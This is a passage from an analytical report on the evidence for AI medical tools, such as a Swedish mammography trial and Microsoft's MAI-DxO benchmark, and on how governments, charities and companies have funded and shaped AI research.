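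The Swedish researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is normal practice in Sweden. In the other, Transpara first scored each image, then one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in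 breast cancer screening*.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light in the following two years. Finding them early may save some lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths, which would take many more years.

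ScreenPoint did not fund the trial, and the funders gain nothing from its sales. But they still had an interest in the result. Sweden is short of breast radiologists, and a public health service that wants to save their time has reason to ask whether screening with AI is no worse than screening without it, as this trial did, and to be pleased with the answer. AI would save less time in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

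Microsoft's system uses a language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests and a fifth checks the others' work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested the system on simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must request any other finding from a second AI model, which holds the case file. A third model grades the final diagnosis.

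In the *Science* version, the system got 83 percent of these cases right. General physicians got 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and the internet, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

The choice of comparison made a large difference. In the 2025 version, Microsoft barred the doctors from looking anything up, partly because they might have found the published cases, and announced that its system was four times as accurate as they were. When the doctors could use references, the advantage fell to 2.3 times. 박 also reports the technology site TechCrunch's criticism that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues accept that generalists would refer some of these patients, but reply that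 no single doctor could master the whole range. That is a fair defence of the system's breadth, but it doesn't show that the system would outperform a hospital's specialists or teams.

The marking itself looks sound. In the 2025 version, the OpenAI model that marked the diagnoses also ran the best version of the system, so it could have favoured its own answers. But Microsoft's physicians also marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on only five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

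The lack of healthy patients is a bigger problem. Every case from the journal involves a real illness, usually an unusual one, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 10 are seriously ill. A system that finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly suspects serious illness in 10 percent of the others would raise 99 false alarms. The journal's cases cannot show whether the real false-alarm rate is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

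Khan and colleagues suggest that AI needs a randomised trial if it decides which patients need attention, because its mistakes could keep people from care. They think INTERNIST-1, an early program that suggested possible diagnoses, could do without one because it replaced a doctor's search of the literature. MAI-DxO chooses tests and settles on a diagnosis, so by their reasoning it needs a trial. The simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to test the tool on real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, starting with triage in the emergency waiting room.

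Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases and published the results in *Science* in April, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports scores of 67 percent for the model and 55 percent for physicians. That 12-point lead is much smaller than the 33-point lead in Microsoft's emergency cases, but the two teams used different models, cases and doctors, so the sponsor may have nothing to do with the difference. Because both teams found AI ahead, Microsoft's result is unlikely to be due only to its interest in selling the system.

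### The evidence behind AI medical devices

AI products already in use rarely have evidence as good as the Swedish trial's. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined the public summaries for 691 that the agency had cleared by 2023. Six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, and three reported outcomes for patients. Nearly half did not describe the design of the study behind the device.

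These summaries understate what doctors now know, because researchers can test a device after clearance, as the Swedish team did with Transpara. But such trials are still uncommon. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* found 86 randomised trials of AI in medical practice worldwide, 81 percent of which reported a positive main result, usually on how well the AI helped doctors detect disease. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The colonoscopy trials mostly count polyps, many of them small, and it is unclear how many cancers their removal prevents.

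The evidence in the FDA's files generally comes from the manufacturer, which pays for the studies and decides which to submit. Most devices reach the market through a route that requires the manufacturer to show substantial equivalence to a product already on sale, which it can often do with stored images.

This route also gives companies less reason to run large trials. If one company pays for a large trial and the FDA clears its device, a rival can claim equivalence to that device without running its own trial. The first company's software may also be out of date by the time the results arrive. The Swedish researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 to test version 1.7 of Transpara. By the time they published their final results, ScreenPoint had moved on to version 2.1.

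## Who paid for the risky bets in AI

Transpara and MAI-DxO both depend on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. For long stretches of the past sixty years, most AI researchers dismissed this method, and most funders followed them. Its history is a good test of the three views on risk because the method took decades to succeed, and governments, charities and companies all had the chance to back it.

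### Open-ended military money

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972) opened an office for computer research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The next year ARPA gave MIT about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. It also funded John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

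Licklider and his successors picked people they trusted and let them choose their own problems. A manager could approve a grant without a review panel, and support usually continued even if the last project had failed. These terms were closer to Manso's ideal contract than those of ARPA-H, which ends projects that miss their milestones.

The risk was scientific, because nobody knew whether a computer could understand English or recognise objects. Taxpayers would have borne the loss, though they got something even from the failures. The MIT project, for example, helped develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

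Companies were more cautious. IBM had employed several of the field's pioneers in the 1950s but dropped most of its AI research around 1960, partly because its salesmen reported that customers found thinking machines threatening.

### Two rounds of cuts

In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct link to a military purpose, and DARPA moved towards projects with fixed goals. From 1971 it spent about $15 million over five years on speech understanding, with the goal of a system that could handle 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met that goal in 1976, but it was slow and accepted only sentences that followed a narrow grammar, and DARPA declined to fund a second round. Carnegie Mellon researchers had also tried statistical methods during those years, and these matured after the DARPA funding ended and became the basis of commercial speech recognition.

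In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. His 1973 report argued that AI programs worked on toy problems but would fail on real ones because of the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step of a plan, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible versions, which a computer checking a million a second gets through in a tenth of a second. A fifteen-step plan has a quadrillion versions, which would take the same computer about 32 years.

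Lighthill was largely right about the methods of the time. But the council responded by cutting its support for the whole field, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. No company replaced the money, and the scientists whose posts and students depended on it lost the most.

Funding returned in the early 1980s, largely because Japan had announced a big national programme in AI computing. DARPA began a programme that cost about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain started its own. Companies bought expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists, and special computers to run them. In 1987 the market for those computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. At about the same time Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut its AI spending sharply. Investors in companies such as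 Symbolics, which later went bankrupt, lost their stakes, and university groups lost their grants.

This episode counts against the view that the state reliably carries the early risk, because public and private funders invested together and withdrew together. A private investor who leaves a falling market may be meeting a duty to protect other people's savings. DARPA had no such duty and could have waited.

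### Neural networks out of fashion

DARPA's open-ended grants also had a weakness unrelated to the cuts, which was that they gave freedom to a few chosen scientists but did little for people whose ideas those scientists rejected. The chosen scientists mostly worked on symbolic AI, in which the computer reasons with facts and rules that people have written down. Neural networks had also begun with public money, when the US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in the late 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks of this kind could not learn some very basic distinctions, and interest in them faded.

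Several modest funders kept neural network research going. In their 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method most neural networks still use to learn from their errors, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams thanked the US Navy's research office and a charity, the System Development Foundation. Hinton moved to Toronto the following year. He disliked depending on American military money, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship that freed him from most teaching.

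CIFAR is a charity funded by Canadian governments and private donors. In 2004 it agreed to back a programme on neural networks led by Hinton, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. The field was then so unpopular that its researchers had trouble getting papers into the main conferences. The programme reportedly cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year at first, and much of that paid for meetings. CIFAR chose a group of people, renewed its support for several years at a time and did not ask for particular results.

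Ordinary public grants mattered too. Canada's research council for science and engineering supported Hinton's laboratory. From the late 1980s, the NSF ran a programme for neural network engineering managed by Paul Werbos, who had described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 thesis. The German research council supported Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on a network with a longer memory, which companies later used for translation and speech. The US Air Force and then the NSF funded Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's development of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

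The telephone company AT&T also funded this work through its Bell Laboratories, which hired LeCun in 1988. His group built networks that read handwritten cheques, and by around 2000 their system was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. But AT&T had split into three companies in 1996, which separated the researchers from the people selling the product. Arora and his colleagues found the same pattern in other large companies.

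In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their network got about 15 percent of the images wrong, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. They trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their three-person company a few months later for a reported $44 million.

The scientific risk in those years was high, but the sums were small enough that taxpayers would hardly have noticed a failure. The career risk was more serious, because a young scientist who chose neural networks in 2004 had poor job prospects. CIFAR's funding did the most to lower that risk, since it gave researchers who believed in neural networks colleagues and a place to send their students.

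The history of neural networks is the best evidence in AI for the view that public and charitable funders take the early risk, but it is biased because people study neural networks for having succeeded. Governments also spent heavily on approaches that failed, and nobody has counted those carefully enough to say how well public funders chose. The history does show the value of having several public funders, since a researcher could try the Navy, the NSF or another country when DARPA lost interest.

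### DeepMind's losses and Google's transformer

By 2012 the scientific risk was lower, and companies began to take larger bets. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, with venture capital and no prospect of a product soon. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's accounts for the following years are a rare public record of what long-term company research costs.

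| Year | DeepMind's loss before tax (million pounds) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 302 |
| 2018 | 470 |
| 2019 | 477 |

In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but nearly all of its income came from other parts of Alphabet, so Alphabet was still setting the value of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind was taking both scientific and commercial risk, because nobody knew whether its methods would lead to general AI or whether Alphabet would earn anything if they did. Alphabet's shareholders would have borne the loss, and they could easily afford it, since DeepMind's 2018 loss was about 2 percent of Alphabet's profit that year. DeepMind's best-known early systems combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, and public funders had paid for both before Alphabet entered.

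Few companies would have accepted six years of losses, but this case is strong evidence that industry can be patient. It also fits the third view, because DeepMind's staff worked on terms similar to those the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its researchers.

In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all at Google, described the transformer, a network that processes all the words of a passage at once and learns which are relevant to each other. Today's language models descend from it. Google trained the largest version for three and a half days on eight chips, or about 670 chip-hours, which would have cost perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 at cloud prices. The researchers' salaries and failed attempts cost far more, but the project was still a small bet for Google. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, had come from Bengio's publicly funded laboratory in Montreal three years earlier.

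Google took little financial risk, and its experience illustrates Nelson's argument about spillovers. Like Du Pont, it could use a general discovery in several businesses, since translation, search and advertising all needed better language software. But it published the transformer design, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. All eight authors eventually left Google, most to found or join start-ups. Google kept a patent and a large lead in expertise, but it could not keep most of the idea's value.

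### OpenAI before it had a product

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its backers promised $1 billion, but by its own later account it received around $130 million in donations. It decided it needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It warned investors that they might lose their entire investment and capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their stake.

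OpenAI's bet was that a language model would keep improving if the company simply made it bigger and trained it on more text. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable connections, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. In between, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published measurements that made the bet easier to judge. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls with the computing power C used to train it roughly as

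loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power, at ten times the cost, multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an improvement of only 11 percent. But the curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude, so OpenAI could forecast a model's loss before paying for it.

The formula turned much of the scientific risk into commercial risk. OpenAI could not use it to predict whether a model with a lower loss would write usable English or computer code, or whether anyone would pay for it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when it began selling access to the model in June 2020, and sales were modest. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Its chief executive has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. News reports put OpenAI's financial loss for 2022 at about $540 million.

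Microsoft and the other investors would have borne most of that loss if the bet had failed, and the employees would have held worthless shares. This is the strongest case for the view that industry takes bigger risks. A public agency would have struggled to do the same, since $100 million would fund about 330 AI grants of the usual American size, $304,000. It would have had to turn down that many scientists to run one experiment, then explain the choice to legislators if the model had been a disappointment.

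OpenAI's funding falls into more than one category. It made its first bets with donated money, then took investors' money when the next steps became too expensive for a charity. The investment paid for computing power but also created new obligations to shareholders.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, drew on almost every kind of funder. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists had tried since the 1970s to calculate it from the order of the molecules in the chain, with limited success.

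| Part of the work | Who paid | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of known shapes, from 1971 | Mostly governments, through research grants and support for the archive | Any single experiment could fail |
| CASP, a contest to predict shapes, from 1994 | Largely the NIH | Nobody might make progress |
| AlphaFold | Alphabet | The method might not work, or might never earn anything |
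| The free database of AlphaFold's predictions, from 2021 | Alphabet and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which governments fund | Predictions might mislead researchers |

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. The archive's curators commonly estimate that repeating one experiment would cost around $100,000, so replacing the training data would cost about $17 billion. That is more than ten times DeepMind's total losses across all projects from 2017 to 2019. The public's contribution to AlphaFold was large but carried almost no risk, because the data already existed. Scientists had studied each protein for its own sake, and most of the experiments had already produced useful knowledge.

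Journals and major funders required researchers to deposit new protein structures in the archive. Without those rules, laboratories and drug companies would have kept many structures private, and DeepMind would have had much less data to train on.

CASP lowered the risk in another way. Every two years its organisers collect proteins whose shapes scientists have found but not yet published, and ask competitors to predict them. Competitors therefore can't cheat or make their methods look better by choosing easy examples. DeepMind won in 2018 with a system that was still too inaccurate for most biologists, then redesigned it and won by a wide margin in 2020. Alphabet could see from the results that its money was buying real progress. When CASP's NIH grant ran out in 2025, Google DeepMind provided temporary support.

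DeepMind published the method in 2021, and its free database now covers more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Baker's academic group had released a nearly comparable program in 2021, after hearing DeepMind outline its approach. Baker's result suggests that publicly and charitably funded scientists would eventually have developed such a method, though they had been trying for more than 25 years when DeepMind succeeded.

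Alphabet kept some of the value. It set up a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $600 million from investors in 2025. When the two companies introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, they held back the code for six months and then released it for non-commercial use only. Mazzucato's complaint about private rewards has some force against AlphaFold 3, but much less against AlphaFold 2, which any company or university can use for free.

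### Public and private spending now

According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in American AI companies came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Grants made up $15.9 billion of the government money and contracts $3.9 billion, and the rest went through more flexible agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. In 2024 the health department supplied 42 percent of the grant money and the NSF 38 percent.

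Those figures cover twelve years of public funding but only one year of private investment. Stanford HAI also puts private investment for 2013 to 2025 at $757.3 billion, of which about $471 billion falls in the twelve years that the public figure covers.

| Billion dollars | Public | Private | Private money per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2024 | 20.4 | about 471 | 23 |
| 2024 alone | 5.9 | about 110 | 19 |

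Matching the years widens the gap, but the two columns still measure different things. The private figure adds up financing rounds in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. As with venture capital generally, only part of that money pays for research, so the figure overstates private research in that respect. It also leaves out research that large companies fund from their own profits, which makes the figure too low in another respect. DeepMind's losses, for example, would not appear in it.

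The public figure includes agencies' contracts to buy AI products, and the Defense Department accounts for nearly three-quarters of the money outside grants. It would leave out research by the government's own scientists unless a grant or contract funded it.

There is also no agreed definition of an AI grant. The index shows annual AI grants rising from about $0.4 billion in 2019 to $3.4 billion in 2022. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, found no growth over a similar period. It counted 19,459 AI grants between 2017 and May 2023, and the yearly number stayed at 8 to 9 percent of all federal grants. The study sorted grants by field of research, while the index is based on AI-related activity in the awards. A cancer project that starts using machine learning would probably count as AI in the index but not in the study. Part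 of the growth in public AI funding may therefore be research in other fields that has started using AI.

Schoeberl and Dohmen also found that 23 percent of AI grants went to companies, compared with 6 percent of grants in all other fields. Most of the recipients they could identify had 100 employees or fewer. Taxpayers therefore fund some of the small AI companies that people usually consider part of the private sector.

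The index reports that the top three states received less than 16 percent of grant money, but its own state figures add up to about 30 percent. It lists $2.37 billion for California, $1.30 billion for Massachusetts and $1.16 billion for New York, or $4.83 billion of the $15.9 billion total. The mistake may have come from using California's share alone, which was 15 percent. The index also reports that Virginia, California and Maryland received nearly 60 percent of the money outside grants, but its state figures add up to about half. Public grants are still spread far more widely than private investment, 76 percent of which went to California companies in 2025.

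Companies also build nearly all the leading systems. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies made 87 (92 percent), universities made one, and five were joint projects. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand for their performance, influence or historical importance. It is a reasonable guide to who can afford to train a leading model but a poor guide to who takes scientific risk, because a clever idea tested on two graphics cards would be unlikely to make the list until a company had scaled it up.

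### Public programmes in late 2026

American public funding for AI is growing in some places and under threat in others. The president's request for the 2027 budget year, set out in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), would cut the NSF from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. AI would get $655 million of that, less than in 2025, although it is one of the administration's priorities. The NSF expects it could then fund 7 percent of proposals instead of 18 percent. If scarcity makes reviewers cautious, as the evidence from the NIH suggests, the proposals most like Hinton's in 2004 would be among the first rejected.

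Congress has not accepted the request. House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut to the NSF, while Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase on November 12 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The two chambers have until December 11 to agree or pass a temporary measure.

The administration's favoured programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data with AI systems. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported that several agencies were contributing. By October the first year's awards covered 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission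 Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

It is disputed how much of the $5 billion is new money. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the programme's director, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If some of the money does come from other research, scientists will have a new tool but lose grants that would have funded their work with it.

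Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The companies risk little by giving credits, which probably cost them less than the stated value and lead scientists to rely on their products.

University researchers who want to train their own models can use a smaller programme, the NSF-led National AI Research Resource. It matches scientists with computers, data and software from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. A pilot that began in January 2024 reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to make the service permanent.

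That pays for staff, a website and user support, but the computing power has to come from elsewhere. The whole five-year award is about half the average private AI investment in 2025, which was $66.5 million. In August NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs, and it has put $83 million into data systems for AI-driven science. These sums would help many university scientists run moderate-sized experiments, but they would not be enough for a university to repeat OpenAI's bet.

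Britain has made a similar attempt with much less private AI investment, $5.9 billion in 2025, or about one-fiftieth of the American total. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion in British public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $454 million in 2024. These contract figures can't be compared with the American ones because they are mostly spending limits and leave out research grants.

Public commitments can also change quickly. In 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including a large supercomputer at Edinburgh. In January 2025 it promised to expand the country's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The next month the University of Bristol opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public machine with more than 5,000 advanced chips, which researchers can apply to use for free.

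## What company money has done to the direction of AI research

Companies now pay for most AI research, though researchers who win time on a public machine such as Isambard-AI can choose their own questions. Critics worry that companies now decide what the whole field studies. With drug trials, the main worry is that a sponsor will tilt the result. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that company ties in machine learning probably affect the choice of topic more than the result, because scientists lean, knowingly or not, towards work that companies can use.

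Critics say that company money has pulled researchers towards quick results, commercial benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and methods that need enormous datasets. Defenders say that companies pay for experiments no grant could cover and share much of what they learn, and both sides could be right.

### Whether the field has narrowed

A field that explores several methods can turn to another if its favourite proves flawed. But a company that keeps funding research on an unfashionable method pays the whole cost and gets little of the benefit. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used this argument, which is similar to Nelson's, to predict that companies would study a narrower range of topics than universities.

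They collected 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted on a preprint server by August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to sort the papers' vocabulary into 557 topics. One of their three measures of variety was the Rao-Stirling index:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of a group's work on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger when fewer papers combine them. The sum runs over every pair of topics. Suppose image recognition and translation are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from AI ethics. A laboratory that splits its work evenly between images and translation scores 0.05. If it moves a fifth of its work to ethics, taking equally from both, it scores 0.176.

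Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of 1,000 papers from each group so that they could compare groups of different sizes. Papers with a company author were less varied on all three measures. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips, while universities did more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. On two of the measures, variety across the whole field grew after 2012 and levelled off from 2017.

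The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published, and most of their estimates suggest that companies did narrower research. But by the t-values they report, only five of the 18 estimates differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level, although their table marks all 18 as significant. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, as were Google and Microsoft.

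Companies took part in only about a tenth of the research, so their own papers could hardly have narrowed the field, but other researchers may have followed their example. Papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and still received about twice as many after adjustment for topic and year. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and accept that some of the variety in university research may be unhelpful, if it comes from researchers who lack the skills or computers to use the best methods.

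### What influential papers valued

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked the qualities that each paper's authors presented as good. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that the readers' agreement scored 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

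Performance appeared as a value in 96 percent of the papers. Efficiency appeared in 84 percent, but only 15 percent of those papers valued using few resources. Authors more often wanted efficient methods so that they could train bigger models. About 68 percent of the papers mentioned no social need, and only two mentioned any possible harm.

In 2018 and 2019, 79 percent of the papers had a funding or employment tie to a company, nearly double the share ten years earlier. Eighty-one percent had ties to universities, so at least 60 percent had both.

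Only two of the 100 papers mentioned harm, so nearly all the older ones omitted it too, even though company ties were about half as common then. Because the omission came before most of the company money, the money probably doesn't explain it. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss their work's effects on society and disclose financial conflicts of interest, so these papers are a poor guide to what authors write now.

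### Professors with company grants

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, asked how many professors take money from large technology companies. They searched the CVs of 267 computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and could determine how 149 of them were funded.

| Professors with known funding | Number | Had a grant or award from a large technology company |
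|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 149 | 77 (52%) |
| Those working on AI | 83 | 48 (58%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 33 | 19 (58%) |

When Abdalla and Abdalla included past jobs and support for graduate study, the number of ethics researchers with financial ties to technology companies rose to 32 of 33. They compare these companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for a great deal of sound research but refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Documents released through lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' reasons. No such documents exist for technology companies' grants, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies intend to influence anyone.

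Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have company funding, which counts against the idea that companies targeted their likely critics. The study covers only four rich universities and doesn't compare what professors studied before and after receiving a grant.

The clearest evidence is of companies putting pressure on their own staff. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. Google also opposed publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, and the dispute ended with the departure of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethics research.

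Social media research, a neighbouring field, shows how company funding could shift what researchers study without anyone falsifying results. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49 percent of the work it examined. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. There were also nearly twice as many papers on why users share misinformation. The pattern fits a company preference for blaming users, though the study cannot show that funding caused it.

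### Researchers who move, and tools that companies share

Companies influence the field by hiring as well as by giving grants. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America joined companies in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. In the life sciences the share was between 30 and 40 percent. The number of AI professors companies hired away each year had risen eightfold since 2006. These figures come from a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, as given in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*.

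The loss of professors could matter more, since each would have trained students. Ahmed also worries that researchers who stay in universities will chase the benchmarks that companies lead. Companies, alone or with universities, had the best system on 26 percent of 20 benchmarks in 2013 and on 90 percent in 2022.

The same economists also describe the public benefits of company research. "Industry being able to do AI research better isn't something to vilify," Thompson says in Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Meta and Google built PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software that most university laboratories use to train neural networks, and released both for free. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were more likely than others to discuss code and the site where programmers share it. About 60 percent of company papers also had a university co-author.

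Public funders have struggled to supply enough computing power. Canadian academics' demand for graphics chips on the national research computers grew 25-fold after 2013, and the system could meet only a fifth of it. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. Thompson has criticised the dominance of companies, although his project at MIT takes money from Microsoft and IBM.

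He argues that medicine divides the work more easily because a university can find a drug target cheaply and leave the trials to a company, whereas a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which leaves no cheap early part for a university to do. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, nonetheless found a division of labour in 25 years of papers. Company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to build the best-performing model, while university teams were several times more likely to write unconventional papers. These differences remained after adjustment for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

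If that pattern still holds, companies can gain from university ideas while hiring away the people who produce them. Each company has reason to hire the best professor it can find, and no company bears the full loss when students then go untaught.

Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging which results people can trust. But judging results can also take computing power that universities lack. Thompson points out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with.

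### Papers that thank a company

Most of these studies count authors who work at companies, but *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) looks at who funded each paper. It covers 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The funding records are from Scopus, a database of scientific papers, and come mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. Of the 78,333 funder names, the study identified 3,136 as companies.

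The share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Papers with company funding received the most citations.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or charitable only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
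| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and colleagues describe the last column as the share of papers with a high citation impact, but this ratio is lower for larger groups with the same citation pattern. Suppose the share of papers with at least c citations is 10 divided by c. A group of 1,000 such papers has an h-index of 100, or 10 percent of its papers, while a group of 4,000 has an h-index of 200, or 5 percent. Medians give a fairer comparison, and the median paper with company money drew about twice as many citations as the median paper with public money.

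Funding type also explains little of the difference in citations between papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say it accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8 percent.

They also measured how often each group of papers cited its own kind and the others. Company-funded papers gave company-funded work a share of their references 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups. That average includes the company-funded papers themselves, so the gap with the other two groups is about 3 points. The paper's title refers to "greater insularity", but company-funded papers were, if anything, the least insular of the three, because publicly funded and unfunded papers each favoured their own kind by more.

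The references in company-funded papers were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 for public funding and about 5 for none, a range of roughly three months. They were also slightly more concentrated, with 77 percent going to the ten most cited fields, compared with 75 percent for public funding and 72 percent for none. All of these differences are in the direction critics expect, but apart from the difference in citation counts, they are small.

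### Why the counts differ so much

| What researchers counted | Papers covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
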